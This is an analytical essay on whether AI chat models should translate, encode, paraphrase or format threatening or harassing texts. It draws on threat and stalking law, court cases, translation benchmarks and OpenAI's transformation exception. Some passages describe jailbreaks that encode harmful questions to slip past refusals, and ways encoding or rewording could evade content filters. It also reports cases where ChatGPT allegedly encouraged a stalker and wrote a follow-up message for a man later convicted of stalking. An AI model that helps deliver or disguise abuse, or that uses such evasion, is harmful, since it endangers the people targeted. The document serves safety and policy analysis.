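# Translation, encoding, paraphrase and formatting requests used for threats and harassment

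## What counts as a transformation request, a threat and harassment

In a transformation request, a user gives an AI chat model such as ChatGPT or Claude a text and asks it to change the language, wording, encoding or layout, without asking for new content. For example, a user might paste in a landlord's letter and ask for it in Polish, or paste in a messy contact list and ask for a spreadsheet. Sometimes the text is a threat. Some of the people who supply threats are laundering them, which means passing abusive content through a harmless-looking task to make it harder to recognise or easier to deliver to its target.

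The user supplies a source text, and the model performs an operation on it and returns an output. The user is whoever types the request. The sender is the person who wants the message to reach someone, the recipient. The user may be the sender, the recipient or somebody else, and it is often unclear from the request which.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, lists the usual operations: translating, paraphrasing, summarising, encoding, formatting and improving grammar. Translating changes a text's language, while paraphrasing changes its wording within the same language. Summarising shortens the text, and encoding swaps its characters for another system of symbols, such as Morse code or a format computers use to exchange data. Formatting mostly keeps the words but rearranges them. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user uploads an alumni directory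 and asks for a table with only the names, class years and phone numbers. The list also includes classifying, though this produces a label for a text rather than a new version of it.

Asking a model to compose a menacing letter is not a transformation request. Nor is asking it to make a vague threat more specific, because the specifics would be new. OpenAI makes about the same distinction. Its transformation exception lets a model transform some content that it would not write itself, but the output may contain only material from the user's input. In practice the distinction is a little less clear, because a translation can require choices that the original does not settle. Translating "your" from English into Spanish, for example, usually requires choosing between a formal and a familiar form.

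Four people might ask a model to translate "I know where your daughter goes to school" into Spanish. The first is the sender, who wants to frighten a mother who reads only Spanish. The second is the mother, who has received the message in English and wants to know what it means. The third is a police interpreter preparing a Spanish copy of the mother's statement for her to check and sign. The fourth is a novelist writing about a kidnapper. The same translation would serve all four, but only the sender's use is abuse.

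### Threats

In ordinary use, a threat communicates an intent to harm the recipient or someone close to them. American courts use a narrower category, the "true threat", which the First Amendment does not protect. *The Mens Rea of True Threats* (Brusie, 2025) takes its definition from the Supreme Court's decision in *Virginia v. Black* (2003), under which the speaker must mean to communicate a serious expression of an intent to commit unlawful violence against a particular person or group. The speaker need not plan to carry out the violence, because the law is meant to protect people from the fear of violence as well as from violence itself.

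Jokes and hyperbole do not count as threats, even when they are violent. In *Watts v. United States* (1969), the Supreme Court concluded from the conditional phrasing of a remark about shooting President Johnson, and from the listeners' reaction, that it was a crude way of stating political opposition during the Vietnam War. The sentence about the daughter mentions no violence, but it can still be a threat. It is useful information from a neighbour who is arranging lifts home, but from a stranger whom the mother has blocked three times, it may well convey an intent to hurt the child. The wording is the same in both cases, so whether it is a threat depends on the context.

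The leading recent case is *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). According to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages between 2014 and 2016 to C.W., a local musician he had never met. She never answered and repeatedly blocked him, but each time he opened new accounts. Some messages were merely overfamiliar, such as a cheerful good morning or an offer to get something from the store. Others suggested that he was watching her, and in others he imagined her coming to harm. According to Brusie, C.W. slept badly, stopped walking alone and cancelled performances as a result.

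The trial court applied an objective test, which required only that a reasonable person would see the messages as threatening. A jury found Counterman guilty, and he received a 54-month sentence. In June 2023 the Supreme Court threw out the judgment by seven votes to two and sent the case back to Colorado. It held that prosecutors in a true-threats case must also prove the speaker's state of mind, which must be at least reckless. A reckless speaker is aware of a substantial risk that others will take the words as a threat of violence and sends them anyway.

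That leaves two tests. Whether a statement is a threat still depends on what it conveys to the person who receives it, but the speaker's guilt depends on what the speaker understood. In the running example, the Spanish output has to be judged by its effect on the mother, who reads it, and any guilty mind belongs to the person who asked for the translation. A model given only the English sentence and the word "translate" has no direct evidence of the effect on the mother or of what the requester understood.

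The justices disagreed much more about the mental element than about context. The majority worried that under a purely objective test people would keep quiet for fear that a court might misread them. Justice Barrett, dissenting, thought the objective test already protected them, because it depends on how a reasonable listener who knows the whole situation would take the words, given the speaker's tone, the audience, the medium and the wider exchange. Brusie rejects a single standard. She proposes that prosecutors prove knowledge, a stricter requirement than recklessness, for an isolated remark, but only an objective threat when the messages are repeated.

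So far the ruling has changed less than its critics feared. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026), the first empirical study of the ruling's effects, found no federal conviction that courts had overturned because of it. Some state courts have vacated convictions over faulty jury instructions, but none has struck down a stalking or harassment statute. Birnholtz and Kugler think this could change. Many courts assume that stalking and harassment laws are separate from the law of threats, and the Supreme Court has not said whether they are right.

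### Harassment

The distinction matters because Counterman was convicted of stalking. The Colorado statute made it a crime to contact someone repeatedly in a way that would cause a reasonable person serious emotional distress and that did cause the recipient such distress. Prosecutors did not need any single message to be a threat on its own. Harassment here means repeated unwanted conduct towards a person that causes fear or distress. It can consist entirely of messages that are each harmless alone.

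The federal cyberstalking statute, section 2261A of the US criminal code (reproduced in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*), has the same structure. The offender must intend to kill, injure, harass or intimidate another person, or to place them under surveillance for one of those purposes, and must use the mail, an online service or a similar facility. The offender must also engage in a "course of conduct" that either puts the victim in reasonable fear of death or serious injury, or causes, attempts to cause or would reasonably be expected to cause substantial emotional distress. The statute also covers fear for an immediate family member, a spouse or partner, or a pet or horse, so a mother's fear for her daughter qualifies.

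Under the definition that FindLaw reprints, a course of conduct requires at least two acts that together show "a continuity of purpose". One message about the daughter's school, however frightening, is therefore not enough for this offence. The second act might be a birthday greeting that would seem harmless if judged alone. A user who asks for a translation of one message has shown the model at most one act in the series.

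English courts have gone further in separating harassment from content. British law makes it an offence to persistently use a public communications network to cause annoyance, inconvenience or needless anxiety. In *Scottow v CPS* (2020), the judges explained that this offence is mainly about the purpose of the communications. They gave the examples of silent calls and heavy breathing, which have no content to judge. *Communications Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, quotes the passage.

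### The British threatening communications offence

Section 181 of the UK's *Online Safety Act 2023* makes it an offence to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm if, at the time of sending, the sender intends someone who encounters it to fear that the threat will be carried out, or is reckless about whether they will. Serious harm means grievous bodily harm, rape, assault by penetration or serious financial loss. The threat can be of harm by the sender or by a third party. Unlike the American cyberstalking statute, the section can apply to a single message. It has been in force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024, and the maximum sentence is five years.

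The sentence about the daughter names no harm, so a defence lawyer would argue that it isn't a threat. A prosecutor would cite the context, including who sent it, what had happened before, and what time it was sent. If the court still could not find a threat of death or serious harm, the CPS points prosecutors to an older, less serious offence of sending a "menacing" message, meaning one that creates apprehension or fear. The sentence fits that description more easily.

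Under section 182, it does not matter whether the person who sends a message created its content, and a person who causes a message to be sent counts as sending it. On that wording, a sender has no defence in the fact that a model chose the Spanish words. The offence also requires that a message be sent. When the model returns its translation, the user has not yet sent anything, and three of the four users in the example never will send it to a person they mean to frighten. The mother may forward the Spanish text to her sister, and the interpreter will pass it to a detective. Both would be sending a message in the broad sense of the Act, but neither intends or recklessly risks making a reader fear that someone will carry out a threat the reader would not otherwise have feared, and the novelist's readers know that the kidnapper is invented.

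Higson-Bliss, a legal scholar at Keele University, argues that the new offence will not overcome many of the problems people found in the laws it replaced. But the emphasis on circumstances is not in dispute. The CPS tells prosecutors weighing freedom of expression to consider who the intended recipient is, whether the message refers to that person's characteristics, whether its terms need interpretation, and whether the suspect knowingly added to a barrage of similar messages. A prosecutor can find these things out by interviewing the recipient and reading the other messages on the suspect's phone.

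Online platforms have to make a quicker version of the same judgement. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, sets the threshold at "reasonable grounds to infer" in its *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) for platforms and search services. This is a lower bar than proof beyond reasonable doubt. A platform asks whether it can reasonably infer the conduct and state of mind that make up the offence, and whether there are grounds to infer a defence. Ofcom warns that context is crucial, and for several offences it expects platforms to consider the user's profile and any information from a complainant as well as the content. A model given only a translation request has no complainant, because the recipient does not yet know that the message exists.

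Ofcom notes that platforms may prohibit more than the law does, and AI developers use similar freedom when they decide what their models will decline. Legal definitions are useful here mostly because courts have spent decades working out what separates a threat from the same words used innocently, and have repeatedly found that it depends on the speaker, the recipient and the situation.

### Refusals and filters

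To keep harmful outputs from reaching users, developers train a model to refuse harmful requests. They show it example conversations in which the right reply is to decline, then reward replies that human or automated graders judge to fit a written policy such as the *Model Spec*. This training gives the model a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so it may decline an innocent request or comply with a harmful one.

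A content filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that scores the user's message, the main model's reply, or both for categories such as threats or harassment. When a score passes a threshold the developer has set, the service blocks the text or flags it for review.

Either tool could block the sentence about the daughter. If it always did, the sender, the mother, the interpreter and the novelist would all have to find another translator. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how common senders are among the people who ask, how well a model can tell them from the others with the context it has, and how much a refusal harms everyone else.

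## What translation, encoding, paraphrase and formatting add to an abusive message

A sender who asks a model to transform a threat already has the threat, but may need help disguising or delivering it. Disguise is the form of laundering that hides what a message is, or who it came from, from a filter, a moderator or an investigator. Delivery is the form that makes a message understandable or credible to its recipient, or possible to send.

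A request counts as laundering only if it meets three conditions. The source text is already abusive, either by itself or as part of a harassment campaign; the task would be ordinary with a different text; and the sender wants the output to disguise or deliver the message. Of the four people who might ask for the Spanish sentence about the daughter, only the sender is laundering.

Senders also find indirect ways to reach victims without AI. After a first stalking conviction, Kurt Obermueller stopped emailing his victim and emailed threats to her family, who forwarded them to her. He argued on appeal that this might be only attempted stalking. The court disagreed because the statute requires a credible threat but does not specify how the defendant must convey it, according to the opinion published by California Courts. In Australia, a man texted a woman asking her to unblock him, then sent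 her more than a dozen tiny bank payments, the Western Advocate reported. He pleaded guilty to stalking or harassment.

### Neighbouring kinds of misuse

Composing a threat and giving advice are not laundering, because neither puts an existing text into another form. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Told a Violent Stalker to Embrace the 'Haters,' Indictment Says* describes a Pittsburgh man accused of harassing 11 women. He allegedly used ChatGPT as a "therapist" and "best friend" that encouraged him to carry on with a threat-filled podcast. If the indictment is right, those conversations may have done more harm than any translation would have, but they were not requests to transform a text.

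Jailbreaking is easier to confuse with laundering, because it sometimes uses the same operations. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a model do something it would normally refuse, and some jailbreaks put a harmful question into a code or a minority language so that the model will answer it. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (Chu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) separates jailbreaking from laundering by whether the task is harmful without the attached text. Asking how to build a bomb is a harmful task whatever else the user pastes in, while "Translate this document" is a harmless task even if the document is harmful.

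In a jailbreak, the user encodes the request to get past the model's own refusal, and wants the answer. In laundering, the user can show the model the source text in plain language, and the output is meant for someone else or meant to get past someone else. Chu and colleagues' category is broader than transformation requests, however. Besides translating, polishing and summarising, their harmless tasks include extending a text and writing a story from it, which, unlike the first three, produce new content.

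### Translation

Translation mainly helps the recipient understand the message. The mother in the running example reads only Spanish, so the English sentence about her daughter's school would not frighten her until somebody explained it.

The mother could paste an English message into a translation app, which limits what a sender who knows no Spanish gains by translating it first. But she might delete a message she can't read, or take it for spam. She can read a message in Spanish without effort, and it may suggest that the sender lives nearby or knows her family.

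The choice between the formal and the familiar "your" in Spanish changes how the message reads. The formal *su hija* can also mean "his daughter" or "her daughter". The familiar *tu hija* can only mean "your daughter", and it implies that the sender is on close terms with the mother, which is unpleasant in itself coming from a stranger. A sender who speaks no Spanish may not know that there was a choice.

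Translation can also disguise a message if the moderator or filter that checks it works less well in the new language. This depends heavily on the platform and the language. Spanish, for example, would disguise little because so many people understand it. AI companies have caught state and criminal operations using their models to translate, but those operations address thousands of strangers and have different needs from a person who wants to frighten one neighbour.

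### Encoding

Encoding, by contrast, makes a text unreadable at a glance, although the scheme is public and anyone who knows it can recover the words. A moderator skimming a page of messages may miss an encoded message, and so may a filter trained mostly on ordinary prose.

The jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues describe are indirect evidence for this. If encoded questions sometimes get past a model's refusals, its safety training doesn't fully carry over to unusual text, and a filter could have the same weakness. But filters work differently from refusals, and a platform can decode text before scoring it, so a jailbreak that gets past a model's refusals is only weak evidence that the same encoding would get past a filter.

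Encoding a threat makes it harder for the recipient to understand. A threat in Morse code will not frighten someone who can't read it unless somebody decodes it for them. Encoding is therefore better suited to messages between people who share the scheme, such as several harassers agreeing on what to do next, than to threats against an unsuspecting recipient.

Unlike encoding, encryption needs a secret key. In threat cases, people have used it to hide their identity rather than their words, since the target has to be able to read the threat. A man named Lidderdale, who pleaded guilty to threatening more than 30 public officials, sent some of his threats anonymously through an encrypted email service based in Switzerland, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

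### Paraphrase

Paraphrase can change a message's tone and remove the habits of wording that would identify its writer. A threat in calm, correct prose may look planned, and so seem more credible to the recipient than a furious, misspelt version that looks written in a temper and soon regretted. The calm version may also get past a filter that relies on detecting insults and swear words. A filter that takes account of meaning is more likely to catch it, because a faithful paraphrase preserves the threat.

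Wording sometimes identifies people. The FBI caught the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, in 1996 after his brother recognised the ideas and turns of phrase in his published manifesto. A thorough rewording might have hidden the phrases, but not the ideas.

Threats to someone the sender knows are usually full of facts, which are harder to remove. Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old from Florida, pleaded guilty in August 2026 to written threats and aggravated stalking. *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case* (Colton, 2026) reports that his ex-girlfriend had kept the anonymous messages she received. Detectives compared them with ChatGPT conversations that OpenAI had passed to the FBI, and said that the messages matched details unique to Zhou. Nothing in the report suggests that he used ChatGPT to reword the messages, but rewording would have left those details in place unless he had asked it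 to remove them.

Removing those details would often spoil the threat. The sentence about the daughter frightens the mother because it shows that the sender knows where the girl goes to school, and few people may know that. Another drawback for senders, as the conversations in the Zhou case suggest, is that using an AI to reword a message can leave a copy of the original with the AI company, which rewording by hand would avoid.

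### Formatting

Formatting can make a threat look official, or turn one text into many addressed copies. Lidderdale did both by ordinary means. The Washington Times (2026) reported that he put the return addresses of law firms, officials' staff and other members of the community on his letters, and addressed some of the letters to officials' spouses. Nearly 50 letters contained a white powder that he sometimes described as ricin. People are more likely to open a letter from a law firm than one from a stranger, so the return addresses helped the threats reach their targets. Neither account of the case mentions AI.

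A familiar layout can also carry abuse that contains no threat. A woman and her family told a man named Roberts that she did not want to hear from him. He responded with a Craigslist advertisement that offered a room for rent at her home and invited prospective renters to "Stop by anytime", according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Because it read like any other advertisement, it could bring strangers to her door.

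Roberts wrote his advertisement, and a model asked to write one like it would be composing. A model is formatting when it sets out a user's text as an official-looking letter, with a date, an address block and numbered paragraphs, but it is composing if it invents a law firm's letterhead or a court reference number.

### What a model adds to the tools people already had

Encoding adds almost nothing to an abusive message, because free converters for Morse code and the common computer formats have existed for decades and give exact results. Formatting adds almost as little. Word processors have long been able to merge a letter with a list of names and addresses, and templates for formal letters are free. A model saves some effort when the list is messy or the user has never done a mail merge, which matters more to someone with 30 recipients than to someone with one.

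Of these operations, translation has the best measurements. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked errors in the output of competing systems and, for most language pairs, scored each passage from 0 to 100. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The table below compares it with an online translation service that the organisers list only as ONLINE-B.

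| From English into | Gemini 2.5 Pro | ONLINE-B |
|---|---|---|
| Serbian | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| Japanese | 85.8 | 78.0 |
| Estonian | 78.8 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 77.6 | 51.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 60.6 | 1.7 |

The Egyptian figure is so low that the service may have returned standard Arabic, which no one speaks at home. If so, the gap there is one of register, which is what makes a message sound local. The test did not cover Spanish, but Spanish is one of the languages translation software handles best, so the gap in the running example is probably closer to the Serbian one than to the Icelandic.

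The difference is larger for harder texts. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 examples, each mistranslated by all but one or two of up to ten translation systems. On a sample of them, bilingual raters gave human translations 81.4 out of 100, Gemini 3.1 Pro 77.0 and Google Translate 39.4. Because contributors chose examples that machines got wrong, the scores are a poor guide to how well these systems translate an ordinary email. They are more relevant to veiled threats, which tend to depend on idiom, slang and tone, all common in the benchmark. Given a recording of a sarcastic German compliment, one system returned sincere praise and another spelled out the criticism. Translation could similarly remove a veiled threat's menace or make it explicit enough to convict the sender.

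The comparison is also going out of date, because free translation tools are adopting AI models. Google Translate began using Gemini for idioms and slang in December 2025, at first in the United States and India and between English and nearly 20 languages (Yao, 2025, *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*). Two months later it began offering alternative phrasings with advice on when to use each (Sheets, 2026, *Get more context and understand translations more deeply with new AI-powered updates*). Between those two updates, OpenAI launched a free translation page, which SiliconANGLE took to be a prototype (*OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate with support for 25 languages*, 2026). Users can refine the phrasing there and ask follow-up questions (eWeek, *OpenAI Quietly Rolls Out ChatGPT Translate to Take on Google*). A sender who wants the familiar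 form of "your" can now get advice on it from a translation app.

A model's speed and price differ much more from a human translator's than from a free app's. Zouhar and colleagues paid about 20 US cents per thousand texts, averaging around 20 words each. A chat model may also refuse, which is a disadvantage for a sender. The benchmark's labels record refusals on 44 examples, some because a model took the text to be harmful.

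A general model probably adds the most to an abusive message by paraphrasing it. Before chat models, software could correct spelling and suggest synonyms, but changing the tone of a whole message while keeping its meaning took a competent writer. The two translation studies don't measure this effect. Their raters judged whether a translation was accurate and natural, not whether a fluent threat frightens people more than a clumsy one. Fluency probably makes some threats more credible, but in other cases broken grammar from an unknown number may be just as frightening.

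### Three hard cases

Suppose the sender asks a model to turn the sentence about the daughter into a polite warning. The result might read like a neighbour's concern about school safety. If the mother would still understand that her child is in danger from the sender, the message is still a threat and the request is laundering. The polite wording disguises the threat, because a moderator who sees only the new version has less evidence of it.

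Some people ask for politer wording because they have reconsidered what they wrote. A father who has drafted a furious message to his daughter's coach, ending in a threat, may want a version that keeps the complaint about the coaching and drops the threat. Someone who wanted to disguise the threat rather than remove it could make the same request, "make this more polite". If the original threat was only implied, the model may not be able to tell whether its rewrite still contains it.

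A landlord might send a harsh letter demanding that a tenant pay £4,000 within 14 days or face a court claim. Translating or formatting that letter is not laundering, even though the landlord means it to be alarming and the claim could cause the tenant serious financial loss, one of the harms in the British threatening communications offence. This is because someone who threatens such a loss has a defence if the threat reinforced a reasonable demand and they reasonably believed it was a proper way to do so.

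The difference between extortion and a valid legal notice lies in what the writer demands and what will happen if the recipient refuses. Tone is a poor guide, because either kind of letter can be polite or rude. A Massachusetts man who had posted a threat on a medical practice's Google review page pleaded guilty in October 2025 to making threats and extortionate demands, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Windsor Man Pleads Guilty to Extortion and Threats*. Formatting demands like those as a formal letter would have given them credibility they did not deserve.

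The last case is a courteous message to someone who has asked for no contact. In Justia's *People v. Lopez*, a woman named Angie complained to the police, and an officer asked Lopez to stop. He went on sending her things, trying to communicate and "running into" her. He had not threatened to harm her, but the appeal court upheld his stalking conviction. Correcting the grammar of one of his messages would have been delivery, because Angie objected to hearing from him at all. It would also have added very little, since the uncorrected version would have upset her just as much.

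A stalking case in Scotland involved ChatGPT directly. Farhan Ali, a master's student at the University of Stirling, delivered food for McDonald's and met a woman at the restaurant where she worked. According to Latin Times (2025), he scared her by approaching her at 11 p.m. while she was emptying the bins, asking for her number and saying he had been watching her at work. He said she smiled and added him on Snapchat. She ignored his thank-you message that night and a later invitation to coffee. He went to the restaurant during her shift and bought a milkshake.

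Ali told the court that he explained the situation to ChatGPT that evening and received advice to message her again, along with suggested wording. In the message he sent, he acknowledged that he might be making her uncomfortable and asked again to meet. She blocked him. She also said he had followed her in his car, which he denied. The court found him guilty of stalking and was due to sentence him in October 2025.

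The woman had ignored Ali, which is a weaker signal than the request Lopez received from the police. Even so, the considerate wording of the third message made it worse, because it showed that he knew his attention might be unwelcome and intended to persist. A threat filter would not have flagged it.

According to Ali, ChatGPT supplied the wording, so he was asking for composition and advice rather than a transformation. If he had written the message himself and asked only for better English, the request would have fit the definition of delivery, and the woman would have received much the same message.

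## The argument that transforming a user's own text adds little risk

OpenAI has published a transformation exception and its reasons for it. In the wording of 27 October 2025, a model should carry out limited requests to transform or analyse text the user has supplied, even if it would normally have to withhold the output. The user has to provide the text itself, not just a title or a link, because the model may not fetch disallowed material.

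The rule comes with two examples, and OpenAI marks a refusal as the wrong answer in both. In one, the model translates into German a user's question about whether cannabis is legal locally and where to get it. In the other, a user wants the alumni directory formatted as a table.

The reasoning takes up one paragraph of the *Model Spec*. Written out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. The user already has the content.
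2. Transforming content that someone already has adds very little risk.
3. Many other tools can encode, format, spell-check or translate a text without advanced AI.
4. People have many legitimate reasons to ask, such as moderating content or labelling it.
5. The model often lacks the context to tell misuse from legitimate use.

OpenAI concludes that the model should comply. The company may then deal with misuse at the system level by blocking particular requests, monitoring for unusual activity and responding to reports.

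### Recipes

The argument fits information hazards best. OpenAI uses this term for detailed, actionable steps towards something illicit or dangerous, such as a methamphetamine recipe with exact quantities, temperatures and times. Someone who has a complete recipe in English and can read it could already follow it. A Spanish copy makes that person no more dangerous, although it might help them pass the recipe on.

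However, a user who has a file doesn't always know what it says. Someone who uploads a recipe in Russian and reads no Russian can't follow it until the model translates it, and people often use translators for this reason. Summarising raises a similar problem if the dangerous part takes up two pages of a 600-page manual that the user would never have finished.

OpenAI closes some of these gaps by barring models from improving disallowed content. A model may not fill in missing parts of such content, refine dangerous details, or correct instructions meant for a harmful activity. For example, if a recipe gives the wrong temperature, the translation should keep the error.

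### Threats

A threat frightens no one while it stays on the sender's phone. In the running example, the harm to the mother begins when she understands the sentence about her daughter's school. Most of the danger of a recipe comes from someone having it, but almost none of a threat's danger does, so whether the sender already has the text is a poor way to judge how much risk a translation adds.

The cannabis example shows the problem with this argument. The user already has the question in English but needs a translation to ask someone who speaks only German. Similarly, a sender who has written a threat in English needs a translation to frighten a mother who reads only Spanish.

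The risk that a model adds by complying is the chance of harm if it complies minus the chance of harm if it refuses. With a recipe that the user can already read, the two chances are about the same. With a threat, the difference depends on what the sender does after a refusal. As an illustration, suppose that 100 senders ask for translations, that every translated threat would frighten its recipient, and that a sender who can't get a translation gives up. Complying adds five frightened recipients if 95 of the senders would otherwise find an equally good translator, and 60 if only 40 would. The fact that the senders already have their texts doesn't affect either result.

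The added risk also depends on the operation and the recipient. Correcting the spelling of an English threat usually adds little risk if the recipient reads English, because they would have understood the original. OpenAI's conclusion is about right in that case, but the reason is that the user could have sent the threat uncorrected.

### The reply that the sender could use another translator

Someone defending the exception could drop the point that the user already has the text and argue only that other tools could do the same job. This is a good argument for a short sentence translated from English into Spanish. Free apps do this well and some now advise on tone, so a refusal might delay the sender by only a minute.

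The reply is weaker for rewording and for languages that free apps handle badly. OpenAI's examples of transformations that other tools can manage are encoding, formatting, spell-checking and translation. They don't include paraphrasing, which the exception also covers and where a general model probably adds the most. Some senders would also give up at the first obstacle, which seems more likely of someone typing in a rage than of someone who has been planning for weeks.

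The reply is also somewhat circular. Google Translate already uses Gemini for some translations, so "other tools" increasingly means other companies' AI models. If each company translates threats because the others do, the premise is true only because they all accept it. For now, a sender can use older translation software that never refuses, so the reply holds for the common languages whatever the AI companies decide.

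Even so, OpenAI wants its models to refuse some requests for help that is easily available elsewhere. In one of its examples, a user asks for help building a spherical bomb and wants its volume in order to buy enough explosives. The model should refuse, although the formula is in any school textbook. OpenAI reasons that helping a user who has indicated illicit intent would implicitly endorse the plan. If a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb without suggesting any plan to build one, the model should answer. On this approach, the availability of other tools can be a reason to help someone whose purpose is unknown, but not someone who has announced a plan to hurt somebody.

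### Legitimate uses, missing context and enforcement

The premise about legitimate uses applies to threats at least as well as to drug recipes. People who receive, investigate or write about threats may need them translated, whereas few people need a drug recipe in a second language.

Missing context is a bigger problem with threats than with chemical recipes. A chemist can often judge from the page whether a recipe would work, but nobody can tell from the sentence about the daughter alone whether it is a threat. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that a model "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or the safeguards outside it.

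But a model's inability to tell whether a request is legitimate doesn't by itself justify complying, since a cautious developer could just as well have its model refuse in those cases. OpenAI's argument also requires the benefit to legitimate users to outweigh the harm from the threats the model helps to deliver. OpenAI asserts that there are many legitimate uses, but gives no figures for the benefit or the harm.

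The enforcement measures also only partly address these requests. Blocking a request could stop a translation before the sender gets it, but a filter that checks only the request has the same difficulty as the model. Monitoring across conversations might catch someone who has translated 30 messages to the same woman, but a single translated sentence is not unusual activity. Reports are limited because the mother receives a text in Spanish and has no way of knowing that ChatGPT produced it.

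Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, people who break the rules may lose access or face other penalties. The mother may already have read the message by the time that happens. A ban could still prevent further messages, which matters because harassers rarely send only one.

ChatGPT conversations left a record for investigators in the Zhou case. A refused request can also leave a record if the company keeps the conversation, so the value of such records is a reason to monitor conversations but not to provide the translation.

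### Whether a threat falls inside the exception

OpenAI's text leaves unclear whether the exception covers threats. OpenAI sorts disallowed content into three categories. Prohibited content consists only of sexual content involving minors, which a model may never produce, even as a transformation. The exception applies to the other two categories. Restricted content includes information hazards and sensitive personal data, while sensitive content, such as erotica or gore, is acceptable in some contexts. At least part of this arrangement is older than the October 2025 version. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists the same treatment of prohibited and restricted content in his summary of the February 2025 rules.

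Neither definition mentions threats. Under the nearest rule, "Don't engage in abuse", models should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals. That rule comes after the heading on sensitive content and the rules on erotica, extremism and hate, so OpenAI probably regards abuse as sensitive. If so, the exception covers the sentence about the daughter, and the model should translate it unless another rule forbids it.

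If abuse does not count as sensitive content, the exception does not apply, but the model should probably translate the sentence anyway. The rule on abuse is a default that users can override with an explicit instruction, as long as the context does not violate other principles. In OpenAI's example, a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him. Because he is also the target, his request amounts to consent.

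The mother is not part of the conversation and has not consented to anything. OpenAI's wording does not limit the override to people who want to be insulted themselves, so a sender's instruction might count. But the professor's case does not support letting one person waive another's protection.

The rule on hateful content is stricter, because users can't override it. It covers slurs, insults and demeaning language aimed at protected groups, such as people of a particular race or religion. The sentence about the daughter contains none of these. If the source text did contain a slur, the exception would probably still allow a translation, since the rule on hate comes under the same heading as the rule on abuse. OpenAI also allows models to reproduce hateful material for critical or educational purposes, which would help a police interpreter.

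OpenAI also treats disallowed content that is written backwards, in cipher or in another language as equivalent to the same content in plain form. This stops a user from getting a new bomb recipe by asking for it in Morse code. The rule has less effect on text that the user supplies, because the exception for such text explicitly permits encoding and translation. The rule also treats content as equally dangerous in any language. That is reasonable for a recipe but wrong for a threat, because translating a threat into Spanish allows a target who reads only Spanish to understand it.

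The rule on illicit behaviour is the one most likely to apply to the sender, and the exception does not override it. A model must refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given someone else the same information. If the sender says the Spanish version is meant to terrify the mother, the model should refuse, as it should when asked for the bomb's volume. If the sender types only "translate into Spanish", the intent is unclear, and OpenAI wants the model to assume the best and comply without first asking what the translation is for.

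The "I" in the sentence does not change this, because the user may be quoting somebody else, as the mother, the interpreter and the novelist all are. OpenAI has its models treat quoted text as information rather than as the user's instructions, and it would be odd to treat it as the user's confession.

### Limits that OpenAI wrote with recipes in mind

The bar on improvements reduces the risk from threats less than the risk from recipes. A threat has no steps to correct, and much of its danger depends on whether the recipient understands and believes it. Better grammar may make it more believable, and the exception expressly allows improving grammar. The bar would still prevent a model from adding the school's name to a message that didn't include it.

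The exception's limit to information is more useful. OpenAI says that a model should not perform a prohibited action just because the action is a "translation" of something the user provided. If a model working as an agent had access to the user's messaging account, the exception would cover translating the sentence for the user but not sending it to the mother. The British threatening communications offence also applies only when someone sends the message.

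OpenAI's remarks on spam and scams offer a better defence of the exception than the fact that the user already has the text. The company says such violations are hard to address through model behaviour because they concern how people use content after the model has generated it. This describes a translated threat well. OpenAI could therefore tell its models to translate the threat and rely on system-level enforcement to deal with the sender. This defence doesn't require claiming that the translation adds minimal risk, though OpenAI would have to show that the enforcement works.

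### Later versions of the Model Spec

OpenAI has updated the document at least three times since October 2025. The December 2025 version added principles for users under 18, according to GuardML's *OpenAI's Under-18 Principles*. The August 2026 changes listed in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) cover teenagers, false premises, the model's own limits and small edits, with no mention of transformation requests.

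The most recent revision is larger. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, announces a reorganisation around five values. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new text similar to the old in philosophy and in practice. He also noticed many line edits, so the exception may no longer have exactly the same wording as in 2025.

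Some of the new language is in tension with the possession argument. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes paying attention to the circumstances of the people affected. If a model has good reason to think the user will send the Spanish sentence, the mother's fear is a foreseeable consequence, and she is one of the people affected.

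The new version also has a subsection on how conversations and memories should inform a model's view of the user's intent. This weakens the premise about missing context, at least for products with memory. A user who has spent a week telling ChatGPT about a woman who keeps blocking him has given it a lot of context before he asks for a translation. Mowshowitz reports that the guidance also includes a warning against overgeneralising from a user's history.

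In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that a user might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email, and that the model can raise this when appropriate. But the model should not treat its guess about what the user will eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. A model asked to reword a furious message could therefore ask whether the user still wants to send it.

His main criticism of the revision is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and are little help with difficult cases. The same is true of OpenAI's two 2025 examples for the transformation exception. Hardly anyone would object to translating a tourist's question about cannabis or tidying an alumni list, and neither text would frighten its reader.

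### What Anthropic and Google have written

Anthropic gives its Claude models fewer fixed rules. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants the models to think and behave. The January 2026 version has no counterpart to the transformation exception. Its few absolute prohibitions cover such things as weapons of mass destruction and sexual material involving children, but not ordinary threats.

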